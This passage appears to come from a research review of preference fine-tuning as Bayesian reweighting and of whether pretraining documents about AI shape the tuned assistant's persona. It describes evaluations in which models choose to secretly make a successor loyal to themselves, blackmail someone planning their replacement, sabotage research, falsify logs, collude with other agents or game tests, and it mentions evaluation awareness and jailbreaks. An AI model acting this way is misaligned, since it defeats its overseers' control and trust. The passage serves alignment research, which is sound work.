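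With β at 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal distribution would have given about 49% to the six valid sequences the model had dropped. Dymetman found that the same small model could represent distributions closer to the ideal, but they produced fewer valid sequences, so the objective scored them lower. When he let the model look back two tokens, it could represent the ideal exactly, but training still collapsed when the penalty was weak.

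Real networks can use all the earlier text in a document, so this obstacle doesn't apply. But they still write one token at a time, while a reward can depend on the complete response. To match the target, a network has to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a high reward.

Training sometimes fails. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tried many settings for reinforcement learning from human feedback on models of about 7 billion parameters. The training loss exploded in 37% of the runs, and only 15% ended with a higher reward than they started with. A search over settings deliberately includes bad ones, so these figures don't describe a carefully tuned run. But they do show that the proof can't be used to predict what an arbitrary run will produce.

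### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because it changes no weights. The researcher draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method can therefore only select from what the starting model already produces.

Researchers usually calculate its KL divergence from the starting model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

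This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. For instance, if a prompt has only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, however large n is.

Best-of-n resembles reweighting but isn't identical. In the example with starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, best-of-4 produces the three responses with probabilities of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34. Reweighting with β at 1 gives the top response a similar share, 0.37, but gives the middle one only 0.27. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so raising the top reward from 2 to 20 wouldn't change its probabilities, whereas reweighting would then produce the top response nearly every time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with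 Memory* (2026) shows that the two methods coincide exactly if the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a particular exponential distribution.

Mukobi and colleagues found best-of-16 to be a competitive baseline. Reinforcement learning beat it when they started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but didn't raise the reward at all when they started from the base model. Beating best-of-16 doesn't show that the model learned something new, because the best of 100 responses might have scored just as well. A better comparison would increase the number of sampled responses until the rewards matched, then look for differences between the two methods' responses.

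### Optimising too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports OpenAI's classic experiment on best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which measured what happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold model.

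The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d × (a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d × (a − b × log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit data up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

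The fall in the gold score is consistent with the Bayesian account, because a model that updates perfectly on misleading evidence will end up with the wrong distribution. This is Korbak and colleagues' first kind of failure, in which the target itself is wrong.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimisation, which is more of a problem for the reweighting account. An exactly reweighted model gets the highest possible reward for its divergence, so a method that best-of-n beats on this measure can't have reached the optimum. Some of the change in the model must have added no reward, and the test of equal-reward odds would detect such changes. However, most of these runs had no KL penalty, so there was little reason to expect them to reach the optimum. Adding a penalty raised the smaller reward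 model's score at a given divergence, as the derivation predicts, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In that respect, it worked much like stopping early.

Reweighting can also explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues listed in 2022 as an open problem for their view. Bai and colleagues had found that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Exact reweighting then raises the average reward by σ²/β, with a divergence of K = σ²/(2β²). The gain therefore equals σ√(2K), which is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

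Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no method can gain more than this if rewards follow a bell curve and the starting model's choices don't depend on the rewards. The number of human comparisons, M, also limits the gain, which grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, K, or of log M, whichever is smaller. Increasing the divergence without collecting more comparisons therefore eventually stops increasing the gain.

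Aouad and colleagues checked the effect of M with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and applied best-of-n and exact reweighting to the same set. The two methods gave almost identical curves. They did not tune a language model, so the experiment shows how an ideal reweighted model would behave. Researchers could use it as a benchmark for real training.

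### Lost diversity and calibration

Preference fine-tuning often makes a model's responses less varied. Song and Zhu cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback can have this effect even while it improves performance on unfamiliar inputs. Mukobi and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI report as evidence that this training also harms calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, for example, 70% of them are correct.

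Reweighting can reduce diversity, although the two may seem incompatible at first. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every response with some probability and concludes that the model can't collapse. But that probability can be tiny. In the three-response example, the model with β at 0.1 still gives all three responses some probability, but it almost never uses two of them.

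Recent papers explain the loss of diversity in two ways. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would lose diversity, because the correct solution to the objective is itself less diverse. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability, and among equally good responses, the one the starting model favoured remains the most likely.

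Other researchers blame the way training approaches the target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence in a direction that heavily penalises responses the target rules out, but only lightly penalises leaving out good ones. A model that can't match the whole target therefore tends to fit only part of it, as Dymetman's three-token model does.

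Each explanation suggests a remedy, and both remedies have had some success. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target by raising the reward of good responses that the starting model rarely gives. This increased diversity without lowering quality, including on tasks without checkable answers. Kruszewski and colleagues used a target that removes wrong answers and keeps the relative odds of the right ones, and changed how training measures the distance to it. On theorem proving, their method found solutions to more problems than earlier methods at comparable precision. These results suggest that both causes contribute, although a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. The test of equal-reward odds would separate the two causes more cleanly, because those odds should stay the same if the model has reached the target and shift if it has settled on part of it.

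Korbak and colleagues traced collapse to maximising reward alone, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training on right-or-wrong rewards alone moves all the probability onto a single answer, which makes the model overconfident. However, Dymetman's analysis shows that if several answers are correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward. The objective then permits collapse but doesn't require it, so the collapse would have to come from the training process.

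Even perfect reweighting can damage calibration. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. The starting model is well calibrated, so it gives A a probability of 70%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, or about 55, so the tuned model answers A more than 99% of the time but is still right only about 70% of the time. Poor calibration is therefore compatible with a Bayesian update over responses, because the posterior is over which response to give, not which answer is true.

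### From responses to speakers

Hubinger and colleagues' conditioning hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model may behave like the pretrained model given an extra observation, as if someone had added a document to its prompt.

They also warn against drawing conclusions about a model from its training objective alone. If all we know is that a model learned to predict, they write, "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", meaning on inputs unlike its training data. The same applies to the reweighting formula, because the objective averages over the training prompts and doesn't constrain the model's behavior on other prompts.

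Suppose developers reward polite answers to questions about cooking. Training could produce a model that is polite about everything or one that is polite only when the question mentions food. Both could match the formula exactly on every training prompt and reach the highest possible score, so the developers could not tell them apart by any measurement on those prompts. Predicting how a model will generalise requires a theory of what it has learned internally, such as Hubinger and colleagues' view that it estimates hidden facts about the world.

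Their account of conditioning has another limit, which they illustrate with an example from earlier work. A model that predicts a security camera's output can learn that the camera will show a diamond in a vault, but it can't learn from this that the diamond is really there, because a thief might have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, a preference judgement shows that people liked a response, but either a sincere speaker or a flatterer could have written it. A model that conditions on such judgements should raise the probability of both, and which one it ends up simulating depends on the prior and on examples where the two would have answered differently.

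### The log-odds curve

For two competing hypotheses about the speaker, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds after n examples = log-odds before + n × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable an example is under the two hypotheses. Suppose a persona starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and each example has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. After 13 examples the odds are still below even, and after 14 they are about 1.6 to 1. If the persona starts at odds of 1 to 100 instead, it passes even odds after 7 examples.

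| Examples | Probability from odds of 1 to 10,000 | Probability from odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 56% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 14 | 62% | 99% |
| 17 | 93% | 99.9% |

The persona seems to appear suddenly when measured by probability, after a long period of little change. The log-odds in both columns, however, rise in straight lines with the same slope, and with the higher prior they reach any given value about seven examples earlier. Altering the pretraining data is one way to change the prior.

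Song and Zhu's results show a line of this kind for choices. If every training round reached its optimum, each would add the same amount to the log-odds of one choice over another, namely the difference in reward divided by that round's β. One correction factor per task was enough to describe all eight rounds, so the log-odds grew in roughly equal steps, each about a third of the ideal size. But the choices were between safety tests or steps in a physics problem, not between personas.

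A straight line in log-odds would be only weak evidence that a model had updated on who was speaking. Networks turn internal scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, so any score that grows steadily produces a straight line. The effect of the persona's prior probability is more informative. If the persona's probability depended on one adjustable number, and ordinary gradient descent changed that number to make the examples more probable, a very unlikely persona would receive a weak training signal because it would contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions. Making the persona a hundred times likelier before training would then cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about a hundred, whereas under Bayes' rule it would save only seven examples. Real networks have billions of weights and are trained with optimisers that rescale each step, so their behaviour could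 fall anywhere between the two.

A researcher could test this without any new pretraining:

1. Choose two personas that a base model can already write, such as a blunt adviser and a tactful one, and estimate their prior odds by sampling answers to ordinary questions.
2. Estimate the likelihood ratio of each training example by comparing its probability after a description of the blunt adviser with its probability after a description of the tactful one. This fixes the predicted slope before tuning begins.
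3. Tune copies of the model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and up to 64 examples, and measure how often each persona appears in answers on unrelated subjects.
4. Repeat with an added line of context that changes the prior odds by a known factor. Include a control set of examples that both personas would be equally likely to write.

The control examples should leave the odds unchanged, even if they improve the model's answers in other ways. The curve may also bend, because sixty-four examples about money are not independent evidence. They also fit a speaker who is blunt only about money. A defender of the account could explain almost any curve by adding such hypotheses afterwards, so the researcher has to list them in advance.

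A preference pair provides evidence through the contrast between its two responses. If a blunt adviser would be three times as likely as a tactful one to write the chosen response, and equally likely to write the rejected one, the pair favours bluntness. If both responses sound like the same speaker, the pair gives almost no evidence about character, even if one response is much better. Most of Olmo 3's pairs contrast a strong and a weak model from the same family of assistants, so conditioning on speakers should change competence a lot and character only a little. This fits the scores for Olmo 3 Instruct, which DPO improved far more in mathematics than in safety, although safety was already near its ceiling.

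## Does changing what pretraining says about AI change the assistant that tuning produces?

If tuning updates a prior over characters, two models with different priors should still differ after identical tuning. Web text contains plenty that could shape a base model's prior about AI systems, including research on how they might deceive people and fiction in which they kill people. Anthropic proposes adding better "role models" to training data, because the existing ones include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Changing this material in experiments has had large effects in some tests and almost none in others.

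### How a pretraining ablation works

A pretraining ablation compares matched models whose pretraining texts differ in one respect, such as extra documents in which AI systems behave well. Researchers test the models before and after identical tuning. Without the first test, if the tuned models didn't differ, it would be hard to tell whether tuning had removed the documents' effect or the documents had never had one.

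Persona selection and conditioning over speakers predict that a gap between the base models will survive tuning, while the strong form of new learning predicts that it will close. Elicitation and superficial alignment make no firm prediction, because they are about abilities and style.

A gap in percentages can nearly vanish even if tuning follows Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose one base model chooses harmful actions 50% of the time and the matched model 10%, and tuning divides the odds of a harmful action by 100 in both. They end at about 1% and 0.1%. The gap has fallen from 40 points to less than one, but the first model's odds are still nine times the second's. A Bayesian account predicts that this ratio will stay the same if the tuning examples are equally strong evidence for both models, while the new-learning account predicts that it will approach 1.

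### Models trained on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that even the base models could cope with the format of the tests. There were four main conditions:

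- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that a blocklist flagged. Terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000" were enough to flag a document, as was a word like "robot" together with one like "kills". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and repeats of other documents filled the space.
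- **Harmful AIs added:** the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a choice and takes the harmful action.
- **Good AIs added:** the same, except that the AI takes the good action.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents in forms such as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each document explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

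The main test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for them.

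All the models then went through the same tuning with data from Olmo 3, first supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, a tenth of them from safety datasets. The scores after tuning therefore reflect both stages, and the DPO data contained little human judgement of how an AI should behave.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents late, either during midtraining only or in a further billion tokens of training after midtraining. The late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the versions that included the documents throughout. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action on the article-based questions. The last two columns differ in the instruction at the start of the test.

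| Training text | Base model | Tuned, "You are an AI assistant" | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Harmful AIs added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Harmful AIs added after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
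| Good AIs added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good AIs added after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The benefit of the good examples survived tuning, which persona selection predicts and the strong form of new learning does not. The benefit also extended to the textbook questions, where the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 39.6% of the time before tuning and 31.3% after tuning with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction. When examples of good AIs were added throughout, the rates were 5.9% and 7.1%.

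The model trained with extra documents about harmful AIs throughout pretraining is a problem for a simple version of persona selection. It was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before tuning and clearly better afterwards. But adding similar documents late left the tuned models somewhat worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

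Each condition was trained only once, because one model took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The published error bars cover variation in the test's wording but not between runs, so some of the stranger patterns could be due to chance. The models are also not perfectly matched, because the unfiltered model started from a checkpoint from an earlier project's pretraining, and the models with documents added throughout saw their data in a different order. The models with documents added late give a cleaner comparison with the unfiltered model, because they share its pretraining.

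### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Adding examples of good AIs helped much more than removing bad ones. On the questions based on articles, filtering out bad examples lowered the base model's rate of harmful choices by 14 percentage points, whereas adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered it by 36. Doing both brought the rate down to 4.2%, versus 9.2% with good examples alone, but most of that extra benefit disappeared after tuning.

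Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AI in difficult situations doesn't learn which considerations matter in them. Their examples of an AI behaving well often show it considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so they contain information about both options. According to the persona selection explanation, filtering would leave the model with a vague idea of what an AI is like, while the added documents would describe a particular kind of AI in detail.

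But the experiment didn't compare equal amounts of good and bad text. The filter removed a broad range of documents, many of them harmless, including a podcast transcript that also advertised a networking course. The added documents described the same scenarios as most of the test questions. Answer order may also have exaggerated the benefit of filtering, because the unfiltered model favoured one answer position most strongly, and averaging over both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%.

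In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kind and dependable AI, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example, and added about 880 million tokens of it to midtraining. This had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The fiction had more tokens, but many of them described scenery and plot, and its situations were unlike those in the test. The result counts against the idea that any good role model will improve the Assistant, although a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to generalise from such stories to a decision about its own successor.

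The personality tests also point to a narrow effect. In base models, the good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed ordinary traits such as openness and extraversion. Tuning then removed most of the differences between conditions in the darker traits. If the documents had changed the Assistant's whole character, more of the change would probably appear outside questions about AI safety.

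### Comparing the odds before and after tuning

The scores allow a rough check of the Bayesian prediction. Before tuning, the unfiltered model's odds of a harmful choice were about 8 times those of the model trained with texts about good AIs added throughout. After tuning, with the "AI assistant" instruction, they were about 5 times as high. Tuning weakened the effect of the texts but didn't remove it, which falls between what conditioning predicts and what the strong form of new learning predicts.

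The results from adding text about AI late in pretraining fit conditioning less well. Tuning lowered the rate of harmful choices from 73.5% to 47.5% in the model trained last on text about harmful AIs, but raised it from 0.9% to 14.4% in the model trained last on text about good AIs. Under conditioning, the same evidence should push both models in the same direction if they interpret it the same way. These rates are averages over thousands of questions, and the test prompts changed slightly after tuning, but neither seems likely to explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

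Forgetting is a simpler explanation. The synthetic documents made up half of the last billion tokens before tuning, and 4 billion tokens of conversations on other subjects followed. Both models may have drifted back towards the behaviour they learned in their shared pretraining. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise in harmful choices to a mismatch in subject, because their documents are about deception and power-seeking, while Olmo 3's safety data is mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests.

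The effect of further training is less clear. According to a LessWrong summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, harmless fine-tuning moves the models back towards their rates from before post-training. But the February 2026 version of the paper found no such return after training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining conditions consistently protected against this.

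### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about good AIs (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same number about harmful AIs, and the third on neither.

All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents. It also didn't use preference fine-tuning, so the experiment tests only whether the effect survives reasoning training. The three models ended with similar abilities.

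On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, models trained on documents about good AIs ranked first, those trained without such documents second, and those trained on documents about harmful AIs last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

OpenAI next ran seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. The model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about harmful AIs scored about the same on five of the seven. The first did better in the blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being.

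The agentic evaluations, in which the model acts over a series of steps, included tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding problems. The models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on text about good AIs did best at not falsifying logs and not colluding with other agents, but worst at verifying long documents honestly.

Models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as the baseline on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about AI safety, however they end, may make the subject more salient and help the model learn good behaviour in later training. But the baseline had no extra documents, so the comparison can't show that the subject of the documents mattered. A control model trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening or tax law, would help to settle this.

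Conditioning can account for the benefit of bad examples, which also appeared in one of Tice and colleagues' models. Harmful AIs in the pretraining text should make a harmful Assistant more likely before tuning, but they could also make the model's predictions of how such an Assistant would behave more precise. Suppose that with vague predictions, each good training reply is 1.1 times as likely from a good Assistant as from a harmful one, and that with precise predictions it is twice as likely. Ten replies then multiply the odds of a good Assistant by 2.6 in the first case and by about 1,000 in the second. This explanation is too convenient if someone adds it after seeing the result, but a researcher could test it by measuring the base models' likelihood ratios before tuning.

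### Why the results might differ

The two studies' findings conflict less than their headlines do. On the original questions, OpenAI found the same ordering as Tice and colleagues, who ran no agentic tests because their models were too weak for them. Perhaps both sets of models mainly learned from the documents how an AI answers in this kind of dilemma. That would be evidence against persona selection, because a character who refuses to deceive its developers in a written scenario should also be less likely to falsify a log.

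A defender could reply that the model learned about fictional AIs and not about the Assistant. OpenAI's example of a good document is about an AI monitor called Astra, and a model need not take Astra's behavior as a guide to its own. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this reply in *Teaching Claude Why*. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They infer that the model then partly leaves its safety-trained character and falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs.

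Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents can affect behaviour far from their subject matter. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, along with stories about AIs behaving admirably, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail in a fictional office scenario fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to lower misbehaviour significantly. These documents describe Claude's character and reasons in detail, and Anthropic was able to refine them against its own evaluations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further by introducing a designed persona during pretraining itself.

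Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about a model specification, which sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. Persona selection predicts this result, which suggests that documents about the Assistant itself may influence the tuned model more than stories about other machines do.

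Persona selection gives no reason for the effect to disappear with **scale**, since larger models can simulate characters better. If it reliably did disappear, that would count against persona selection, because its proponents mean it to describe the most capable assistants. So far there is no clear trend. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used 300 million tokens of documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs to one special context. When they later trained a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice inside that context, it behaved better elsewhere than a model trained without the documents. The result did not hold robustly for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, which suggests that the details of training matter more than size.

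If **timing or amount** is the explanation, that would only limit the scope of persona selection. A few hundred million tokens may be too few to change a prior built from trillions, or may come too late. Neither seems to be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens added late, not far from OpenAI's 340 million, and Kutasov and colleagues used much less. But OpenAI's model had probably seen far more ordinary text about AI beforehand, so the same number of documents may have changed it less.

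**The type of post-training** is a more promising explanation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by the rules of a charter or by price. They gave one model documents about charter-following dispatchers, gave a control model unrelated text, and tuned both on cases where the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. With supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points over the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheap crew.

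Yet reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effect. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted while a smaller Claude model went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. That training rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers. OpenAI also found, without using any earlier documents, that mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits into ordinary reinforcement learning improved behaviour well beyond the training examples. So what the training rewards may matter more than which algorithm it uses.

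If training on checkable tasks removes differences in character, the weak form of persona selection can still hold, but only for assistants tuned mainly on conversations. Marks and colleagues already expected their account to hold less well after heavier post-training. The strong form, which says the Assistant's character explains all of the system's goal-directed behaviour, would be hard to defend, because training that contains little information about character would have changed what the model does.

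**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI suggests it as a possible reason for good scores, since training on documents full of AI-safety scenarios could make the tests easier to recognise. This could explain why both sets of documents beat the baseline in chat, but it can't easily explain why documents about good AIs and documents about harmful AIs led to different multiple-choice answers, since both sets should make a test equally recognisable. If evaluation awareness were the main cause, we could infer little about the Assistant's real character from the scores, so they wouldn't be evidence for or against persona selection.

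### Overriding the documents with a few examples

Baines and colleagues also measured how easily contrary examples override midtraining. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter or about profit, and then on 8,192 tuning examples that fitted both motives. The models followed the motive from their documents in 90% and 92% of cases where the two motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the tuning examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%.

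Baines and colleagues take this as evidence that midtraining is brittle, which is a fair conclusion for a developer who relies on it. The result is much weaker evidence against conditioning. Of the examples, 8,028 fit both motives equally well, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence about motive. The other 164 all favored the new motive. If each were only 1.1 times as likely under the new motive as under the other, together they would multiply its odds by about 6 million. By that standard, it is surprising that the model with documents about profit still chose the cheaper crew 46% of the time.

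Another result from the same experiment is harder for persona selection to explain. After the contrary examples, the charter model mostly chose by price, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A simpler reading is that tuning changed how the model performed one task without changing its statements about itself. Tuning could instead have selected a hypocritical persona, since pretraining text contains many hypocrites, but nothing in the examples suggested hypocrisy. Most of these results come from one run per condition, and the tuning was supervised.

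### An ablation that would separate the explanations

Midtraining is cheap enough for a design that varies these factors one at a time:

1. Take one base model and prepare three sets of documents of equal length, about good AIs, harmful AIs and subjects unrelated to AI. Write each AI set twice, once with fictional machines and once with the name of the future assistant.
2. Train on each set with at least three random seeds, and give every model the same light supervised fine-tuning.
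3. Make three copies of each result. Tune one by DPO on human judgements of conduct, one by reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and one by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.
4. Test before and after each stage on the scenarios from the documents, on new written dilemmas, in ordinary chat and in agentic tasks. Record the odds of harmful choices as well as the percentages, and how often the model remarks that it is being tested.

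Persona selection predicts that the documents naming the assistant will affect all four kinds of test, and that DPO will preserve much of the difference in odds. If, in models large enough to do the agentic tasks, even those documents changed only the answers to familiar scenarios, it would be hard to argue that they had changed the assistant character. If the effect generalized widely but disappeared after training on mathematics and code alone, the account would hold for preference fine-tuning but not for reasoning training. The copies tuned by DPO would fill the largest gap in the existing work, since no study described here compares matched models just before and just after training on human preferences.

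## Does tuning pick up a persona planted in pretraining?

If tuning selects a character that the model learned in pretraining, a developer should be able to write a new character into the pretraining text and get the tuned assistant to adopt it. Tice and colleagues changed what pretraining said about AI systems in general. In August 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reported a more specific test, in which researchers had one invented speaker comment on millions of web documents, then checked whether tuning gave the assistant that speaker's values.

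### An invented speaker in the pretraining text

The researchers took 500 billion tokens from the collection that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for Olmo 3. A classifier scored every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful). They selected all documents that scored 3 or more, plus a random sample of safer ones with the same total number of tokens. Together these came to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. The researchers inserted a comment of about 53 tokens into each one, so the comments made up 0.55% of the training text.

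Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the comments based on a constitution with 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm, autonomy and the use of power. Each comment is in the first person, responds to the text above it and cites relevant articles by number. For example, in the middle of an advertisement for a fake cure, the speaker might cite an article on honesty and object that sick people will put off real treatment.

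A special token that stands for "assistant" comes before every comment. The model can't attend to a comment when it predicts the rest of the document, so it learns what people write on the web separately from what this one speaker thinks of it. Most of the documents are probably harmless, even in the half that the classifier flagged. A stronger model reread 975 documents with the top score and judged 61% of them benign.

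### Five models with the same tuning

The researchers trained five versions of the model on matched data:

- **Ordinary:** the documents without comments.
- **Filtered:** the same, except that the model didn't learn from documents the classifier called harmful.
- **Early:** comments throughout pretraining.
- **Late:** comments only in the final stage of pretraining.
- **Early and late:** comments throughout and then again in the final stage.

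They did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations, 90% of them ordinary requests and 10% about safety. The model that had written the comments also wrote the answers in these conversations, in the same character and with the same numbered citations. There was no preference fine-tuning, so the results show what supervised fine-tuning can pick up from pretraining.

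One evaluation presents 678 scenarios with four actions each, only one of which follows the constitution. The researchers count 217 of these scenarios as hard because a small model from another developer usually gets them wrong without seeing the constitution. Another evaluation uses moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark, whose scenarios the comments never target. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available to patients. The score is how often a model prefers the risky action. The researchers rechecked the benchmark's labels, found only 42.8% of them clearly correct, and used only the dilemmas with correct labels. They also ran eight tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Most of these tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

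### Early and late comments

After tuning, the larger early model chose the constitution's action in 66.7% of scenarios, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. In the dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often. Late comments had little effect on either score. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas and the hard scenarios was much larger at the larger scale:

| Advantage of the early model | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
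|---|---|---|
| Over the late model, dilemmas | about 4 points | about 19 points |
| Over the late model, hard scenarios | about 7 points | about 14 points |
| Over the ordinary model, dilemmas | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Over the ordinary model, hard scenarios | about 6 points | about 18 points |

Two scales are too few to establish a trend, especially since the number of parameters and the amount of text increased together. Each model comes from a single training run, and the error bars cover only variation between test questions. Rankings can also change easily, as the jailbreak results show. In the blog version of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which covered only the 1.7B models, early comments worked better against jailbreaks than late ones. A reader objected that the difference came mainly from one test, and one of the researchers agreed. In the full paper, late comments work at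 least as well as early ones on these tests.

The early and late models also differ in more than timing. In the late model, training on comments alone replaced the last stretch of ordinary web text. That doesn't seem to explain its poor scores, because the model with both early and late comments had the same final stage and kept the early model's advantage. A bigger worry is that the paper's main text says the late stage used all the documents with comments, while an appendix says it used only the harmful ones. In a separate experiment with 1.7B models, commenting only on harmful documents weakened the effect on constitution scores. If the appendix is right, part of the early model's lead may come from also having seen comments on harmless text.

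If the early advantage is real, it is a problem for the strong form of Bayesian conditioning. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion, so the same comments should have the same effect whether they come early or late. Persona selection can explain the result more easily, since a network might build a richer character from comments spread over all of pretraining, but its proponents didn't predict it.

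### Persona binding

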